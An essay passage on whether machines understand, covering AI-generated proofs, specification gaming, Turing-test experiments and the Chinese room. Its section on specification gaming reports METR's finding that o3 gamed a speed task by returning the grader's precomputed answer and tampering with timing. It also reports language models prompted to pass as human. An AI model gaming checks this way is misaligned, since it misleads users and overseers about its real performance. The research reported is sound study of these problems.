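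Thurston also describes having "killed" the study of foliations, a topic in geometry, by quickly proving several dramatic results as a young researcher and publishing them in a style that few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay away from the field, although many interesting questions remained. The proofs were correct, but hardly anyone else had learned the way of thinking behind them.

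Thurston wrote the essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics, citing his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget that it was a reply. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. Lean provides the reliability they wanted, but not the human understanding Thurston wanted.

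But Thurston's argument is about what a proof does for other people, so it can't show that whoever produced the proof lacked understanding. Thurston understood foliations well, even though many readers of his papers did not. Likewise, an AI that produces a proof no person can follow might or might not understand it.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a rule that addresses a concern like Thurston's. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why people study them. Each paper for the 2027 conference therefore needs a video of an author explaining it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties.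 An author must appear on screen, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The conference received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

The video is itself a fairly weak behavioural test. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, so someone could learn a good explanation by heart, like Ryle's chess player who recites maxims but plays badly. The committee says it worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but nobody asks questions in a recorded talk. The rules also concern only the human authors. A person has to give the talk, so a language model could clearly explain its own proof and still not qualify.

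### Whether finding a new proof takes understanding

Some people would say that the machine has already passed a harder test than the video, because nobody can memorise a proof that doesn't exist yet. Luck is not a serious explanation either. If a proof has a hundred steps, with ten plausible options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, and OpenAI's agents produced only about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 10¹¹, on Navier–Stokes. They must have had some way to tell promising routes from hopeless ones, which is a large part of what people mean by understanding a subject. On an ability-based account, this is very strong evidence of understanding.

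One reply is that people had already chosen the approach. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years building blowups out of infinitely many layers of flow, though the forces they needed were not smooth. A reader of Computational Complexity argued that once researchers know which approach to explore, a guided search with a checker at the end can do the rest. That fits the use of 10,000 agents fairly well, but it fits the order of events less well, since the agents arrived at their solution before GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours putting it into Lean. The agents must have had some way of judging a very long argument before the full check. They had also already solved an unforced problem about frictionless fluids, and OpenAI used that solution to prompt the work on Navier–Stokes.

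Another reply is that understanding should carry over to other problems. When readers of the same blog debated whether a solution can fail to advance the science, one pointed to Grigori Perelman, whose proof of the Poincaré conjecture introduced techniques that mathematicians have since used elsewhere. An examiner could test a machine for this by changing the problem, for example by asking what happens to the vortex if the force is removed, or which steps fail if the pulses are weaker. A system that answered such questions correctly before anyone had published the answers would show more understanding than the finished proof does. The proof is already good evidence of mathematical understanding, but it doesn't establish how far that understanding extends.

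### Programs are correct relative to a model

The Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations that treat a fluid as continuous at every scale. Real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the proof establishes a fact about a model of water. Proofs about programs have the same limitation, with more immediate consequences. A comment on Cook (2026), *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, distinguishes whether a programmer implemented what they wrote down from whether they wrote down the right thing. Formal verification checks only the first. The commenter adds that making proofs easier to produce still helps with the second, because people can revise and recheck a specification more often.

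The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a deeper version of this point in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising Moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

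Smith argues that designers always begin with a simplified model of the world and write both the specification and the program in terms of it. A proof of correctness relates the program to the specification, but the computer acts on the world, and no proof shows that the model fits the world. Suppose a programmer proves that a car park's payment machine always charges what the tariff board lists. The machine measures each stay by subtracting the arrival time from the departure time. One autumn night the clocks go back from 3:00 to 2:00. A driver who arrives at 2:30, before the change, and leaves 75 minutes later, at what is now 2:45, pays for 15 minutes. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a model in which clocks never go back.

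The programmer can add clock changes to the model, just as the radar's designers could add the Moon. Smith replies that every model leaves something out, since that makes it usable. People's models do too, so Smith's argument doesn't show that machines can't understand the world. The people assessing the radar alarm did better than the machine because they could use knowledge from outside the model to doubt its output. A proof of correctness doesn't show whether a machine can do that.

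### Vehicles in the park

Laws are specifications too, and lawyers have argued about whether anyone can apply one without knowing what it is for. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concludes that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In those cases, judges can't deduce the answer from the wording and have to consider what the law should achieve.

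The American legal scholar Lon Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that purpose matters in the core as well. He imagines local patriots who want to put a military truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but the other man seems much closer to what the law was meant to prevent.

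If Fuller is right, a machine that matched only the words would give the wrong answer in some of the clearest cases. Hart's defenders dispute this. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that the memorial truck shows that a rule's plain meaning can lead to a bad result, not that the rule lacks a plain meaning. Officials may also have good reason to follow the wording, because a park keeper who decides what each rule is for has a lot of power. So a person or machine that follows a rule literally may still understand its purpose.

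An examiner can find out more by choosing cases where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. A library might ban food from its reading room to protect the books. The wording excludes a sealed jar of honey in a display case, which poses no risk to them, and allows an open pot of ink. A machine that could identify both problems and explain how a sensible librarian would handle them would have some grasp of why the rule exists. The examples need to be new, since any large language model has probably read about Fuller's truck.

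### Getting exactly what was asked for

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, expected machines to cause trouble by doing exactly what people told them to. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared them to the enchanted broom in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water until the boy nearly drowns. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner realised production should have stopped. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about. Wiener concluded that people who can't stop a machine in time had better make sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

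Researchers now call behaviour *specification gaming* when it satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known early example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

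A high score was a good sign of racing well among people who were trying to win, but it stopped being one when a training process pushed the score as high as possible. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target." The law grew out of the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation about monetary policy that statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy tended to collapse when governments relied on them for control.

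Programs that game specifications today often have far more information about what people want than earlier ones did. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to make a piece of software run faster. The scoring program timed the software and compared its answer with a correct one. In one attempt, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this matched what the user intended, and o3 answered no every time.

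The boat and o3 did much the same thing, but probably for different reasons. The boat's program received images of the game and a score, and nothing in its training rewarded it for working out why people hold races. It most likely failed because it didn't understand the purpose at all. The model o3 could identify the purpose, at least when asked, but didn't act on it, so its failure looks more like a lack of caring than a lack of understanding.

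An examiner can separate these explanations by telling the machine what the task is for and then giving it new cases. If the machine can't predict which results the user would reject, it still hasn't grasped the purpose. If it predicts them correctly and produces them anyway, it represents the purpose but doesn't act on it. The examiner should ask for the prediction before the machine acts, because a machine that recognises a cheat afterwards may not have considered the user's intention at the time. The instructions should also explicitly rule out shortcuts, in case the machine took the task to be a contest in which any way of scoring was allowed. If the machine then stops taking shortcuts, it is harder to tell whether it is acting on the purpose or obeying one more explicit rule.

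## The Turing test: conversation as the criterion

An examiner who writes every question in advance can check only the cases they thought of, but in a conversation they can follow up an odd answer or change the subject. The French philosopher René Descartes relied on this flexibility in 1637, when he argued that a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but could never arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* suggests that Descartes would therefore have accepted open-ended conversation as a good test of whether a machine thinks, though he expected every machine to fail it.

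### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to pass the test now named after him. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

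Turing wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, and he thought that absurd. Typed messages keep appearance and voice out of the contest, since Turing saw no more reason to penalise a machine for its looks than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

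The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and after about thirty seconds gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. So a wrong answer can still be a good move in the game, where the standard is what a person might plausibly say.

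The philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) argues in an introduction to the paper that Turing offered the test only as a criterion for thinking, though later writers often report it as a definition. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing told BBC listeners in 1952 that he didn't want to define thinking. He also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and such a machine could fail the test. Passing is therefore at most a sufficient sign of thinking, just as breathing unaided is enough to show that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. Philosophers still dispute whether passing is even sufficient, and the best-known argument that it isn't uses Ned Block's imaginary machine with stored answers.

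Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He gave this as a forecast, though people sometimes treat the implied minimum success rate of 30% as the pass mark. In the BBC discussion he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, so he evidently thought that five minutes with an average interrogator was a much easier test.

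### The argument from consciousness

Turing answered nine objections, including one that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. The objection most relevant to understanding came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

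Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of Jefferson's argument, only the machine itself could know whether it was thinking. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that anyone else thinks. Instead of arguing about this, people usually follow what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to give it up rather than accept that they couldn't know whether other people think.

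Turing added that teachers already use a version of the game, without the human rival, when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a student really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an interrogator questions a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine says that it wouldn't scan. It agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

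On an ability-based account, answers like these are strong evidence of understanding, because they draw on poetic metre, the weather and what flatters people, and they have to fit questions the machine could not foresee. They are weaker evidence of feeling. People have reasons besides conversation to think others are conscious, such as their similar brains, bodies and upbringing. Someone can therefore doubt that conversation alone proves a machine is conscious without doubting that other people are. Turing's reply works well against a critic who demands certainty, but not as well against one who wants another kind of evidence. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

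### Language models take the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the first machines to pass a controlled version of the game. Their first two experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A later replication brought the total to 489 participants.

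In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After at most five minutes, the interrogator judged which of the two was human. A system's *win rate* is the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose it over the person, so a system that nobody could tell from a person would win about 50%. The two experiments produced 1,023 games.

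Some of the language models received only a basic prompt. It contained recent news, the instructions that human players saw, and a statement that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Others also received a persona, with instructions to act like a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a check on the interrogators. ELIZA follows simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. If someone types "My mother takes care of me," it can reply "Who else in your family takes care of you?" without any information about mothers. If the interrogators had mistaken even ELIZA for a person, their mistaking a language model for one would have meant very little.

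| System | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance against it. Both models passed with the persona. With the basic prompt, they failed among the undergraduates, although their overall win rates exceeded the 30% that Turing forecast.

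Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, which is an odd kind of pass. In a sense they could tell it from a person, because anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that some people also seem more human than others, so a machine may seem more human than most people and still be humanlike.

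Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The extra time helped interrogators little, if at all, against the language models.

All these games took place in English, with players in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because far less Finnish text is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each of their 36 judges typed questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers side by side. The games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

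Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with an identification ratio, treating any verdict that a judge marked as uncertain as undecided:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 at chance. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. The model passed by the standard the researchers had registered in advance.

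The sample is small, though. Given how much the verdicts varied, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.30 and 0.36. At 0.3, judges would be right about twice as often as wrong. The experiment also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to confirm that these judges could spot one. The researchers told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could write one of similar length.

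The judges' reasons are more informative than the overall ratio. Judges gave a verdict after every question and at the end. In 58 of the 178 verdicts, they relied mainly on language, such as grammar, slang or typing errors, and their ratio was −0.35, well below chance. In 23 verdicts, they mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times (−0.57). Judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes (0.14), or for known weaknesses of language models (0.29).

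Earlier researchers had used the same kind of game to study whether people can pass as members of a group they don't belong to. Language was consistently the cue that best exposed an impostor. The Finnish judges also relied on language, but the machine could write colloquial Finnish on request, so they reached the wrong answer.

### Intelligence or humanlikeness

GPT-4.5 won twice as often with the persona, which told it to be shy and use slang, but the model itself was the same. Those instructions didn't make it much more intelligent. Jones and Bergen argue that the models still passed, since every AI system needs some instructions and an unprompted model would admit to being an AI. That is a fair defence of the result, but it doesn't make the win rate a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can do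 neither.

The basic prompt already stated the models' goal, so the persona supplied something they had not worked out for themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that takes. ChatGPT 5.2 did better at figuring this out in the Finnish experiment, at least when given it as a separate task. Segersven and Henttonen asked it to suggest a prompt for a convincing imitator, then used the prompt it wrote. It recommended incomplete sentences, forgotten details and light sarcasm, and warned against lists and constant friendly approval.

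Most interrogators weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's style of language. Some judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Verdicts that picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, or more precisely how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. This would explain the persona effect, because people form that idea partly from tone and slang. Real people might also win more often if someone coached them to play the same character.

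In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that Turing's game tests for humanlike intelligence. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there certify that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Everything that passes can fly, but aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. French thought that passing Turing's test would likewise show intelligence, but that the test was too narrow to be useful because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

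French's interrogator exposes the machine by asking questions that French calls *subcognitive*, which draw on associations people pick up unconsciously. The interrogator might ask for ratings, from 0 to 10, of "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, or dry leaves as hiding places. "Flugly" suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" to an English speaker, and French doubted that anyone could program in all such associations. The interrogator puts fifty to a hundred of these questions to a group of people beforehand, averages their ratings, and picks as human whichever witness comes closer to the average.

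A machine might instead learn the associations from text. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney reported that a simple program could give humanlike answers to subcognitive questions by measuring how close together words tend to appear across millions of web pages. French and a colleague disputed this in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. Language models learn far more from text than Turney's program did, so they test French's claim better. Their success in San Diego and Finland counts against his prediction that no machine without human experience could pass. But it doesn't refute his argument about subcognitive questions, because neither experiment used his method of first polling people and then comparing the ratings.

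The persona effect supports the other half of French's argument, that failing the test is weak evidence about intelligence in general. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games with the basic prompt, even though it had the same knowledge and trained network as it did with the persona.

### How demanding the test has to be

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people greatly underestimated how hard Turing's test was. In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, he called it a "conversation-stopper", hard enough that even the sternest sceptic should accept a pass. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, summarises Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong" if interrogators use it well, but that weakened versions are widespread.

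Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick test for a great city. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city with all of these almost certainly has much more. But a small town that knew the test could pass by hiring some musicians, a basketball team and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. Dennett held that nobody could prepare for the full Turing test in this way, because the interrogator can ask about anything.

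A persona prompt looks rather like the town's preparations, because it adjusts the features that interrogators are likely to notice in a few minutes of small talk. By Dennett's standard, the San Diego experiments were probably a weakened test, although fifteen minutes of questioning is harder to prepare for than four fixed requirements. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest longer games, expert interrogators, rewards for correct verdicts and practice with feedback.

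An interrogator who makes the questions harder, for example by asking for a difficult proof, may identify the machine because it answers too well. The machine would then lose the game by showing more understanding than the person, unless it pretended not to know the answer. Dennett's defence doesn't solve this problem. To test understanding, an examiner would do better to drop the human rival and judge the answers directly, as in Turing's oral examination.

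### Passing as a member

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied *interactional expertise*, which lies between mimicry and full expertise. Someone who has it is fluent in the language of a specialism but can't practise it. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and a physicist answered the same written questions about the field. Of nine specialists who compared the answers, seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's and two thought Collins was the physicist.

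Collins and colleagues also found that colour-blind people could pass as people with normal colour vision, because they had heard others talk about colour all their lives. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, since they had seldom heard anyone discuss what it is like. The colour-blind players are a problem for French's claim that a convincing witness must have had the relevant experience, because they had learned the language of colour without it.

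On Collins's approach, a witness passes as a member of a particular social world, and the outcome depends on the judges as well as the imitator. This fits the persona effect, because an imitator has to know which group it is meant to belong to. It also helps explain why LLaMa won 65% of its games on Prolific but only 45% among undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Even familiarity with a group may not be enough to pass. In earlier games, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

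Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. If so, a pass is evidence of understanding, but mainly an understanding of how a group talks about its world. People usually gain that competence by living among the group. A language model gains it from text, so it may have gaps where members seldom write things down. In a Turing test among rock climbers that Segersven and Ilkka Arminen published in 2025, the model knew the facts and slang of climbing but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The San Diego interrogators, by contrast, gained little by asking about human experiences. People have written a great deal about falling in love, and an interrogator who asks a stranger about it has no specialist knowledge to check the answer against.

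## The right answers from the wrong process: look-up tables and the Chinese room

In the 1956 preface to *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that a machine with a stored response to every possible situation could meet Turing's criterion without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. Such a machine would have an answer ready even in an open-ended conversation, where the interrogator can ask about anything. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes their conclusion that a definition of thinking has to involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

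### A conversation written in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block explained how such a machine would work. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

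A more compact version stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator can type only "yes" or "no" and takes three turns, the machine needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 stored replies, because each reply has to fit everything that came before it. A fourth turn adds 16 more.

Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Yet its replies are as sensible as a person's, and would have been just as sensible if the interrogator had typed something else. LOOK-UP, the table of falls, fails at two and a half seconds, but Block's table has no gaps. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

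To show that people already think this way, Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who learned this would stop admiring Jones's chess, though his moves would be no worse. Block doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their mental processes were quite different from ours. His argument rules out one kind of process, and he admits he can't say much about what the right kinds have in common.

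McDermott objects that the table need not contain anything a programmer thought of. If scientists one day wrote a program that modeled a whole human mind, someone could run it on every possible input and store the results in a table, much as programmers speed up software by saving answers instead of recalculating them. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the stored version too. His example shows that Block can't always trace a clever reply to a clever programmer. But it seems more natural to credit the program that worked out the replies than the table that holds them, just as we credit a pianist with playing the piano rather than the recording.

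### A table too large to build

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. By his rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The compact version has to allow only for the interrogator's fifty sentences, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ stored replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

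The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the same point with a much simpler task in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A person who can't add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to give their sum. The person could use a giant book with a chapter for each possible first number, a section within it for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty. They would turn to the right place and copy out the sum printed there.

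| Task | Entries in a complete table |
|---|---|
| Adding two one-digit numbers | 10² |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ |
| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰⁰ |
| An hour's conversation, by Block's estimate | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

Levesque thought that no one could build a table with more than 10²⁰ entries. A table of that size would be useless for lists of twenty numbers, since the chance that it included a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

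A short pamphlet can replace the giant book. It contains a 10 × 10 grid and instructions for using it one digit at a time. To add 7 to 158, the person looks up 7 and 8 in the grid and finds 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1. They look up 1 and 5 and find 06, write down 6 and carry 0, then look up 1 and 0 and find 01. The answer is 165. By repeating this for every number and every column, they can add the whole list. Levesque argues that someone who memorises the book can't add, but that someone who memorises the pamphlet can. The pamphlet also relies on a table, but the table is small and the method extends easily to longer lists and longer numbers.

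Any device that reliably adds such lists and is small enough to fit in the universe therefore has to take the numbers apart and work out the answer. It may use an unusual method. In 1962 mathematicians published a way of multiplying long numbers that is much faster than the one children learn and looks quite different, but it is still multiplication. Levesque concludes that if nobody can fake sums by looking them up, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation that way either.

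McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot have replied to Block that Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world, where the table can't exist. Behaviour can therefore still serve as practical evidence of understanding, and an examiner can rule out a complete table by asking questions nobody could predict. If the questions leak, however, a table could pass, since a thousand-question exam needs only a thousand entries. The argument also doesn't rule out a partial table combined with tricks. Block suggests that a modest store of conversations plus some rules like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening.

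But the size of the table doesn't justify defining intelligence by behaviour. Suppose someone defined a genuine banknote as one that no expert can tell from the real thing. The definition would be wrong even if every forger so far had been clumsy, because a perfect forgery would still be a forgery. Likewise, Block's machine only needs to be possible in principle. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that intelligence consists partly in avoiding impossibly large searches, and a defender of the definition could add this as a requirement. Block replies that the defender would then be judging the machine by how it produces its answers, which is what Block wanted the defender to accept.

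Also, the size argument shows only that a successful machine must compute. Levesque admits that someone who follows the pamphlet may not realise they are adding, or even that the marks on the page are numbers. This may not matter much for addition, but someone who doesn't know what any Chinese word stands for can hardly be said to understand Chinese.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle made this the basis of the best-known argument against machine understanding in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because the group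 had given it information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said the program literally understood the stories.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to others, and he can recognise the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the characters he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those. The argument has five premises:

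- By following the rules, Searle runs the same program as a computer that answers questions in Chinese.
- Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
- If Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
- The same would be true of any other program he might run.
- Connecting the program to cameras and motors wouldn't change this.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, programs have syntax but no semantics, because they handle symbols by their shapes, which mean nothing to whatever is running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a later version of the argument that doesn't use the room. In it, Searle says that computation is defined by its form, that minds have contents, and that form alone can't supply those contents.

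Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. He allows that people might build another machine with the brain's physical powers out of different materials. But he thinks that such a machine would understand because of those powers, and that no program could provide them by itself.

### Four replies

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese even if he doesn't. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

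This answer assumes that no part of Searle can understand anything that Searle himself doesn't. The assumption is doubtful. A laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s games console. The imitation console exists only inside the laptop, but it can load games that the laptop's own operating system can't open. Searle's response to the idea of a separate Chinese subsystem is that it would know only that one squiggle follows another, while his English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Defenders of the systems reply would say that this describes what Searle knows about the symbols, and that what the subsystem knows is the point in dispute.

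Levesque doubts that Searle could memorise a book that gave him perfect Chinese conversation and still not know the language. Some books would teach him Chinese, such as one that told him to translate each question into English, think of an answer and translate it back. But Levesque's evidence comes from addition, which people can do without knowing what the symbols stand for, so it gives little support to the claim that Searle would learn what the Chinese words mean.

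The *robot reply* is that cameras and motors would make a difference. A computer that controlled a robot could see hamburgers and pick them up, so its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that a program isn't enough by itself. He then imagines doing the computer's work inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese from it. His answer again relies on what he himself would know, but someone who thinks the whole robot understands wouldn't expect the person inside to notice.

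According to the *brain simulator reply*, a program could understand a story even if Schank's program doesn't. Suppose a program copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker understands the story, it seems arbitrary to say that the copy doesn't. In response, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the brain. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity and not its power to produce understanding. Block holds a similar view of a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. He thinks it would be calculating paths and not doing philosophy.

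Many readers find it hard to believe that the pipes understand Chinese, but it is also hard to believe that a brain does when it is described one cell at a time. Searle never says which physical powers produce understanding. Until someone does, nobody can check whether a computer lacks them, so the dispute over this reply remains unresolved.

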